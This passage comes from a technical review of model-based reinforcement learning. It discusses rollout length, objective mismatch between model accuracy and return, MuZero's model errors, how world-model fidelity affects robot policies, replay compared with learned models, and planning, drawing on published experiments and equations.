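If imagined steps resembled the recorded ones, a cutoff at the 90th percentile would end rollouts at about one step in ten, so the average rollout would last about ten steps. At that setting, the score fell to 5 or less on 16 datasets. In these failures, the critic greatly overestimated the policy's actual return, as the edge-of-reach explanation predicts.

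This test shows that short rollouts are dangerous in an agent with no other protection against overestimated values, but not that they are worse in general. MOBILE combines short rollouts with a penalty and averages 80.0 on the same 12 D4RL datasets, practically the same as NEUBAY's 80.1.

### Where conservative methods still win

NEUBAY set the best average score on 7 of 33 datasets, although only three of these gains were statistically significant. Over whole benchmarks, it came behind the best conservative method that uses a model:

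| Benchmark | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best conservative model-based method |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL robots | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL robots | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Adroit (robot hand) | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| AntMaze (four-legged robot in a maze) | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

The type of data explains much of the pattern. NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of 11 datasets with poor behaviour, 5 of 7 with better and fairly varied behaviour, and only 3 of 15 with competent but narrow behaviour. When the data show a decent way to act and little else, it is hard to outperform methods that keep the policy close to the data.

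Adding a penalty to NEUBAY sometimes helped a lot, for example raising its score on the hopper's "medium" dataset from 54.2 to 105.8. But averaged over the 12 D4RL robot datasets, a small penalty changed almost nothing, and the strongest one lowered the score to 57.4. In AntMaze, even the smallest penalty cut the average on four tasks from 43.2 to 5.0, so a lack of caution can't explain NEUBAY's weakness there. Ni and colleagues blame narrow data, frequent contact with walls and rare rewards.

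Two of NEUBAY's settings were chosen for each dataset by testing policies in the real environment. This is common practice, and the rival methods were tuned this way too, but it isn't possible for someone who has only a fixed dataset.

Long rollouts can also work together with penalties, as MOReL showed in 2020. MOReL halts a rollout wherever the model is unreliable, so it never queries the critic about those states. ADM-v2, which another group developed at the same time as NEUBAY, runs rollouts for the full 1,000 steps and also uses a penalty. Ni and colleagues report that it gains most from long rollouts when the penalty is strong, and that very long rollouts can hurt performance when the penalty is weak.

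### What would decide between them

Model errors don't always compound, and cutting a rollout short creates an error of its own, which weakens the case for short rollouts. With fixed data and a critic without safeguards, this truncation error can ruin a policy even when every prediction is correct. But the successful long rollouts needed a rule for stopping early, a network whose outputs couldn't grow without limit and, on some tasks, a penalty. In MBPO's test on the hopper, 200-step rollouts did worse than short ones. NEUBAY's success with fixed data also doesn't show that long rollouts would help an agent that can correct its critic by acting in the environment.

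A simulator makes it possible to measure both errors in the same rollout. Let $V$ be the policy's true value, $\hat V$ the critic's estimate, $s_H$ the state that the policy really reaches after $H$ steps and $\hat s_H$ the imagined one. The error in the critic's target is then

$$\underbrace{\sum_{j=0}^{H-1}\gamma^j(\hat r_{t+j+1}-r_{t+j+1})+\gamma^H\big[V(\hat s_H)-V(s_H)\big]}_{\text{due to the model}}+\underbrace{\gamma^H\big[\hat V(\hat s_H)-V(\hat s_H)\big]}_{\text{due to the critic}}$$

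To find $V(\hat s_H)$, a researcher can set the simulator to the last imagined state, if that state is possible, and let the policy continue from there. Repeating this for rollouts of 1, 5, 20, 100 and 500 steps would show at what length one error becomes larger than the other. The starting states and the total number of imagined steps should be the same for every rollout length, since both can affect the policy independently of length.

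Parts of this experiment have been done. Sims and colleagues compared learned and exact models, but only with rollouts of one or five steps. Ni and colleagues varied the length, but only with learned models and fixed data. The most informative missing run would repeat MBPO's hopper test, with real data still coming in, and add NEUBAY's stopping rule and layer normalisation. If rollouts of 200 steps matched or beat the short ones, long rollouts would have failed originally because the model was run where it was unreliable. If they still did worse, and the model's share of the error was small, neither compounding nor the critic's last estimate would explain why short rollouts work better in this test.

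## Does a more accurate model produce a better policy?

A more accurate model doesn't always produce a better policy. Some offline policies got much worse when Sims and colleagues replaced the learned model with an exact simulator. But robot policies have done better after training in video models that follow actions more closely. Both results could hold if the benefit depends on where the model is accurate and how much the rest of the agent relies on it.

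### Fitted to predictions, judged by return

A model is trained to predict accurately, but its designer wants a high real return. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) calls this gap objective mismatch. Value equivalence addresses the same problem.

To measure the mismatch, they collected 1,000 models of a pole balanced on a cart and 2,400 models of the half-cheetah robot. All came from PETS, an algorithm that chooses each action by searching over an ensemble's predictions instead of training a policy. For each model, they compared the likelihood it assigned to a set of transitions with the average reward its controller earned over ten trials.

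Controllers using models that assigned higher likelihood to recordings of expert behaviour tended to earn more reward, although with a lot of scatter. There was no clear trend when likelihood was measured on transitions spread over the whole state space. A controller that keeps the pole nearly upright gains little from good predictions about a pole swinging wildly, but those predictions count just as much in the average likelihood.

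The mismatch between accuracy and reward also appeared while a single model was training. With cart-and-pole data from the whole state space, the controller's reward peaked well before the model's accuracy on held-out data. After 500 passes through the data, the reward had already fallen, but accuracy was still slowly improving. Choosing the most accurate version of the model would therefore not have given the highest reward.

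Lambert and colleagues started with a model whose controller earned a reward of 176 out of about 180. They used an optimiser to change only the model's last layer, about 1 per cent of its parameters, to lower the reward without lowering the likelihood the model assigned to the data. The reward fell to 98, and the likelihood rose slightly. Ordinary training does not search for such a model, but a policy can still exploit the errors of an ordinarily trained one.

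Giving more weight to transitions near the best trajectory improved control when data were scarce, but this weighting requires knowing that trajectory in advance. Training only on transitions very close to it made control worse, because the model had not learned what happens when the controller strays from that trajectory.

*A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) surveys many other remedies. One of the most direct is to train the model and the policy on the same objective. *Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) derives a lower bound on the policy's real return, and improving either the model or the policy can raise this bound. A classifier learns to distinguish real transitions from imagined ones, the model learns to produce transitions that look real, and the policy learns to avoid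 states where the model's transitions look unrealistic. An algorithm loosely based on this bound was competitive with earlier model-based methods and better on some tasks where exploration is hard. This gain is useful, but it doesn't suggest that mismatch was the main limit on the earlier methods.

### MuZero's model is most accurate near its own play

MuZero should be less affected by objective mismatch, because it trains its model on rewards, values and policies. He et al. tested this by comparing the discounted reward that the model predicted for a sequence of actions with the reward the same actions earned in the real environment. They trained 30 agents each on Cart Pole and a deterministic version of Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout.

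In the first test, which used the agent's own behaviour, the model's errors were close to zero over short horizons but grew steadily up to the longest ones tested. Those were ten steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and five in Breakout, the same lengths as the rollouts MuZero had used to train its models. So the model wasn't fully value equivalent even for the policy that had collected its data.

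They then checked every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four actions in the other two environments. In all three, the model's error was larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. This pattern seemed to become clearer with training, perhaps because the agent's behaviour became less varied.

They also saved each agent's model and policy at different stages and used each model to evaluate the policies from the other stages. Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models gave very inaccurate evaluations of later policies. A longer search won't find a better policy if the model's evaluations don't rank it higher. The pattern was weaker in Breakout, where five steps may be too few for the policies' rewards to differ.

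A final experiment tested how well MuZero's learned model supports planning. It removed the value network from MuZero's search and estimated the value of each new state by playing random actions in the model. The search ran with and without the policy prior, the policy network's probabilities that normally guide MuZero towards promising actions. Without the prior, search in the learned model worked to some extent in Cart Pole, though much less well than search in the true environment. It failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout.

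With the prior and enough simulations, search beat the policy network alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but the improvement was much smaller than with the true environment. In Breakout, search didn't beat the policy network.

He and colleagues conclude that the prior not only saves time but also keeps the search among actions that the agent often takes, where the model has data and makes smaller errors. They confirmed this in Cart Pole, where the simulated paths after 2,000 training steps had smaller value errors with the prior than without it. The prior therefore has a similar effect to an uncertainty penalty, although MuZero never estimates its uncertainty.

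The planning test was harsh because its searches ran up to 16 steps ahead in Cart Pole, 128 in Lunar Lander and 32 in Breakout, far beyond the five or ten steps of training. The results show that the model can't replace a simulator, but it may still be useful in ordinary MuZero, where the search relies on the value network after a few steps. With the value network in place, the agents played much better with search than without it throughout training. He and colleagues speculate that the model helps mainly by giving the agent a richer way to represent values and policies. They didn't test agents such as EfficientZero, which add a consistency loss and whose models may generalise better.

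### Where fidelity pays

Many world models compress each image into a few discrete symbols, which can lose small but important details. *Diffusion for World Modeling* (2024) introduces DIAMOND, which generates images by diffusion instead, and reports that better visual detail can improve the agent's play. DIAMOND's mean score on Atari100k was the best at the time for an agent trained entirely in a world model.

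However, its median was lower than Dreamer 3's, so the benefit was uneven across games. Lu and colleagues' test in Pong showed that the extra detail also didn't make the model a reliable simulator.

Zhou and colleagues ran a cleaner test on two simulated robot tasks. They changed only the world model and kept the starting policy, starting states, reward model and learning rule the same. The image error in the table is LPIPS, which measures how different two images look and is 0 when they are identical.

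| Policy trained in | Image error (head camera) | Adjust a bottle | Press a bell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (imitation only) | – | 70.7% | 72.7% |
| Ctrl-World | 0.318 | 76.6% | 78.5% |
| WoVR, adapted to three cameras | 0.231 | 83.2% | 90.6% |
| WoVR+ | 0.148 | 91.8% | 93.8% |
| The simulator itself, without a data limit | 0 | 94.5% | 98.8% |

More accurate models gave better policies on both tasks. Each success rate comes from 256 random starts, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance, but the overall trend probably isn't. The earlier comparison of WorldSync with Ctrl-World on real robots also supports this trend.

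Image error is still only a rough guide to policy quality. The figures in the table are for recorded actions. When Zhou and colleagues used actions from an exploring policy, WoVR's wrist-camera images were slightly worse than Ctrl-World's by the same measure (0.322 versus 0.311), but the policies trained in WoVR did better. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), from a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, warns that realistic video can be unreliable for control if the model loses track of hidden states or of what actions cause.

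### Ranking policies is easier than training them

Several recent studies test this more directly by running existing policies in a world model and comparing their success there with their success in the real world. For WoVR+, the correlation was 0.97 over six combinations of task and policy, with 120 attempts each in the model and on the real robot. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.88 for a model trained on a robot's undirected play.

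A less accurate world model can misjudge the best policies. *PrimeSim* (2026) evaluates eight policies in a simulator and in two world models. The paper's new model ranked all eight correctly, with an average error of 2.8 percentage points. A standard video model, fine-tuned on tasks from the same benchmark, underrated the three best policies by 12 to 18 points, so a designer who relied on it could have discarded the best one.

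In *DreamTrue* (2026), the weaker model made the opposite mistake and showed successful grasps where the robot had failed, which inflated the scores of poor policies. Training the model to follow actions more faithfully cut the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 points. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), training for stable multi-step rollouts also improved the ranking, although tasks still looked too easy in the model. That result is based on only five real attempts for each policy on each task.

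The training target also matters. In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), models whose latent states were trained to be predictable matched the real success of three robot policies more closely than models that relied on image reconstruction alone.

These studies make a good case for using accurate world models to evaluate policies, but training is a harder test. As far as the studies report, the policies had not been optimised in the models that scored them, so training could not have taught them to exploit those models' errors. A model that ranks ordinary policies almost perfectly can still greatly overrate an unusual policy that only an optimiser would find.

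The evidence is weaker for language-model agents. *Dyna-Think* (2025) finds a correlation of at least 0.32, for every model tested, between how accurately an agent predicts the results of its actions on each task and how often it succeeds. A correlation of 0.32 accounts for only about 10 per cent of the variation, though the paper calls it strong, and it may arise simply because some tasks are easier both to predict and to complete. More persuasively, adding world-model training while keeping the policy data the same raised prediction accuracy by 16.8 percentage points and also improved success.

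### Does the model add anything to its data?

Even an accurate model may be unnecessary if the agent can learn as much from recorded experience. Many model-free agents use experience replay, which stores real transitions in a buffer and trains on them repeatedly. Van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides point out in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?* (2019) that a replay buffer acts as a perfect model of the transitions it contains. They argue that replay should do at least as well as a learned model used only to generate experience from recorded states, because replayed transitions contain no model errors.

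"When to Use Parametric Models in Reinforcement Learning?" compared two agents on 26 Atari games. SimPLe trained its policy only on a learned model's predictions, while Rainbow, a model-free agent, replayed past experience and was adjusted to learn from less data. Rainbow matched SimPLe's median score after 70,000 interactions, compared with SimPLe's 102,400, and was about 25 per cent ahead by 100,000. It scored higher on 17 of the 26 games. It used 3.2 million replayed transitions, while SimPLe used 15.2 million imagined ones, which also take more computation to produce. The agents differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the model, but it showed that an agent can match SimPLe's data efficiency without a learned model.

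Combining a model with replay can also make learning unstable. Suppose that there are two states, no rewards, and a value function with a single adjustable number $w$, which values the first state at $w$ and the second at $2w$. The correct value of $w$ is zero. If the agent always updates the first state and the model always predicts the second, then with $\gamma=0.99$ the target is

$$0.99\times 2w=1.98w$$

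Any positive $w$ therefore grows, and the target grows with it. Updates that start from the second state would pull $w$ back down. If the two next states are equally likely, $w$ grows without limit when more than about 68 per cent of the updates start from the first state.

This failure can happen even when the model is exact, because it comes from a mismatch between the states the agent updates and the states the model predicts. Van Hasselt and colleagues prove that uniform replay of whole episodes avoids the problem when the value function is linear. Sims and colleagues later found a similar failure in offline agents with short rollouts.

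Models still have some advantages over replay. A replay buffer contains only the actions the agent took, whereas a model can predict what would happen if the current policy took a new action in an old state. MBPO relies on this, and giving its model-free counterpart as many updates on real data hardly helped. Dreamer 3 also still outperforms most newer model-free agents when data are scarce.

A pretrained video model can also contribute knowledge that isn't in the robot's data. In Zhou and colleagues' test, a policy trained directly in the simulator with the same amount of interaction reached 68.8 and 79.3 per cent on the two tasks, well below the policy trained in WoVR+. However, the direct method needs a lot of fresh interaction, so an agent with replay might have come closer. Dreamer 4's gain from imagination training is further evidence that a model can improve a policy without new data,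 but the other agents in that test learned by imitation, not by reinforcement learning with replay.

### What planning contributes

van Hasselt and colleagues expect models to be more useful for choosing actions than for generating training data. The agent's current state is often missing from the buffer, so replay can't help it look ahead. A wrong prediction also does less damage here, because the agent acts on it, sees the real result and can correct the model.

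An agent can also plan backwards, using the model to predict which earlier state and action could have led to a real state. If the prediction is wrong, the agent updates the value of a state that may not exist, instead of corrupting the value of a real one. In a small maze with four rooms, backward planning learned faster than forward planning but did slightly worse than replay late in training.

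*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen et al., 2020) measured the value of planning by removing parts of MuZero's search. The eight tasks included Atari games, simulated robots, the puzzle game Sokoban and Go on a small board. Scores are scaled so that an untrained policy gets 0 and full MuZero gets 100.

| Use of multi-step search | Median score |
|---|---|
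| None (one step of lookahead, for training only) | 46.7 |
| To compute training targets | 68.5 |
| To choose actions during training | 66.7 |
| For both | 90.3 |
| For both, and to choose actions in the final test | 100 |

During training, using search to choose actions helped about as much as using it to compute better targets, because it gave the agent better experience to learn from. When the trained agent was tested, search helped only slightly on most tasks, but it was crucial in Go and in Acrobot, where the agent has to swing up a two-link arm.

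Most of these benefits didn't require an especially accurate model. Looking only two steps ahead during training gave reasonable results even in Go and Sokoban. Replacing the trained agent's model with the exact simulator raised its score by a median of only about 2 points. In Ms. Pac-Man, the score more than doubled with the largest search, but the simulator also revealed hidden information, such as when the ghosts would stop being edible. In a separate test, Hamrick and colleagues also trained MuZero to reconstruct its observations, which made the model slightly more accurate but didn't change the overall pattern of results.

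In the MuZero tests on Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, by contrast, planning with the true environment worked far better than planning with the learned model. This is probably because He and colleagues had removed the value network, so their search depended on long rollouts. Hamrick and colleagues kept both the value network and the policy prior, so their search relied much less on the model.

Performance collapsed with a breadth-first search that ignored the prior and considered every action equally, even when the search used the exact simulator. The value network was apparently unreliable for actions that the policy rarely took, and a perfect model couldn't correct its errors.

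Planning with the simulator helped agents handle unfamiliar mazes in a simplified version of Pac-Man, especially when they had trained on only a few mazes. But their scores levelled off far below those of agents trained directly on the new mazes. An accurate model therefore has limited value if the policy and value function don't generalise.

### Accuracy has to follow the policy

A model can be accurate on its training data and wrong wherever the new policy goes. Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, show how much this can cost. They use costs instead of rewards, so a lower total $J$ is better. Suppose that a designer fits a model once to a fixed dataset and finds the best policy $\hat\pi$ in it. For any other policy $\pi'$,

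$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi')+\frac{c^{\hat\pi}+c^{\pi'}}{2}\,H\,\epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the model's average L1 error on the data, and $H$ is a constant that grows with the square of the effective horizon. The factor $c^\pi$ measures how badly the data cover a policy. It is the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of how often the policy visits a pair to how often that pair appears in the data.

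For example, suppose the model has an L1 error of 1 in a region that makes up 1 per cent of the data, and no error elsewhere. Its average error on the data is 0.01. If the new policy spends half its time in that region, $c^{\hat\pi}$ is at least 50 and the average error for that policy is 0.5. This is likely when the model underestimates the region's cost, because training then favours policies that go there.

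Ross and Bagnell remove $c^{\hat\pi}$ from the bound by collecting new data in every round:

1. Find a good policy in the current model.
2. Collect half of the new transitions by running that policy, and the other half from a fixed exploration distribution, such as an expert's behaviour.
3. Add them to all the earlier data, refit the model, and repeat.

If the policy exploits an error in the model, the next round's dataset includes the states where this happened. After enough rounds, the method either finds a good policy or shows that no model of the chosen type can fit all the data. A model fitted only once can have a low training error and still produce a bad policy, so the training error can't be relied on to expose the problem.

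The bound still contains $c^{\pi'}$, so the data must cover the behaviour of some good policy, which is why half of it comes from the exploration distribution. Without that half, the model could remain wrong about a good option that the current policy never tries, as in the pessimistic version of the corridor.

On a simulated helicopter with 21 state variables and four controls, the method beat fitting a model to data from a single fixed source on every task, with all three exploration distributions tested. An earlier method, which used expert data only in the first round, improved at first and then stalled.

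The expert controller for hovering used the simulator's true equations, simplified to a linear model around the hovering position. Noise and delays often pushed the helicopter away from that position, where the simplified model was less accurate. The new method fitted its linear model to the states the helicopter reached, and its controller eventually beat the expert's.

*Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) measures the same problem in ScienceWorld, a text-based simulator of science tasks. A model that kept learning from the current policy's experience predicted 84 to 86 per cent of results exactly throughout training, while a fixed model's accuracy fell from 81 to 68 per cent as its policy changed. The fixed model also predicted about half of the steps that ended an episode, compared with about three quarters for the updated model. Only one run used a fixed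 model, but the decline is consistent with MBPO's earlier finding that error rises as the policy moves away from the data.

### An experiment that could settle the question

Each existing test is incomplete. Lambert and colleagues compared thousands of models but trained no policies in them. Zhou and colleagues did train policies, but they used only a few models, and those models also differed in design.

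In a better experiment, researchers would train a hundred or more world models on the same data, varying their size, training time and loss function. They would then train a policy from scratch in each model, with the same learning algorithm and number of updates, and measure each policy's return in the real environment. The controls would be a policy trained in the exact simulator and a model-free agent with replay.

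Before training the policies, researchers would measure each model's error on held-out data and how well it ranks a fixed set of policies. After training, they would measure its error on the states that its own policy reached. If the first two measures predicted the policies' real returns, designers could choose a model before training any policy in it. If only the third did, they would have to keep testing the model as the policy changed.

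Researchers should run the experiment with both frozen models and models refit on each new policy's data. If accuracy mattered much more for the frozen models, that would explain why agents such as Dreamer 3 can play well with weak simulators. If policies trained in the exact simulator did no better than those trained in an average model, the next improvement would have to come from the critic or the learning algorithm.
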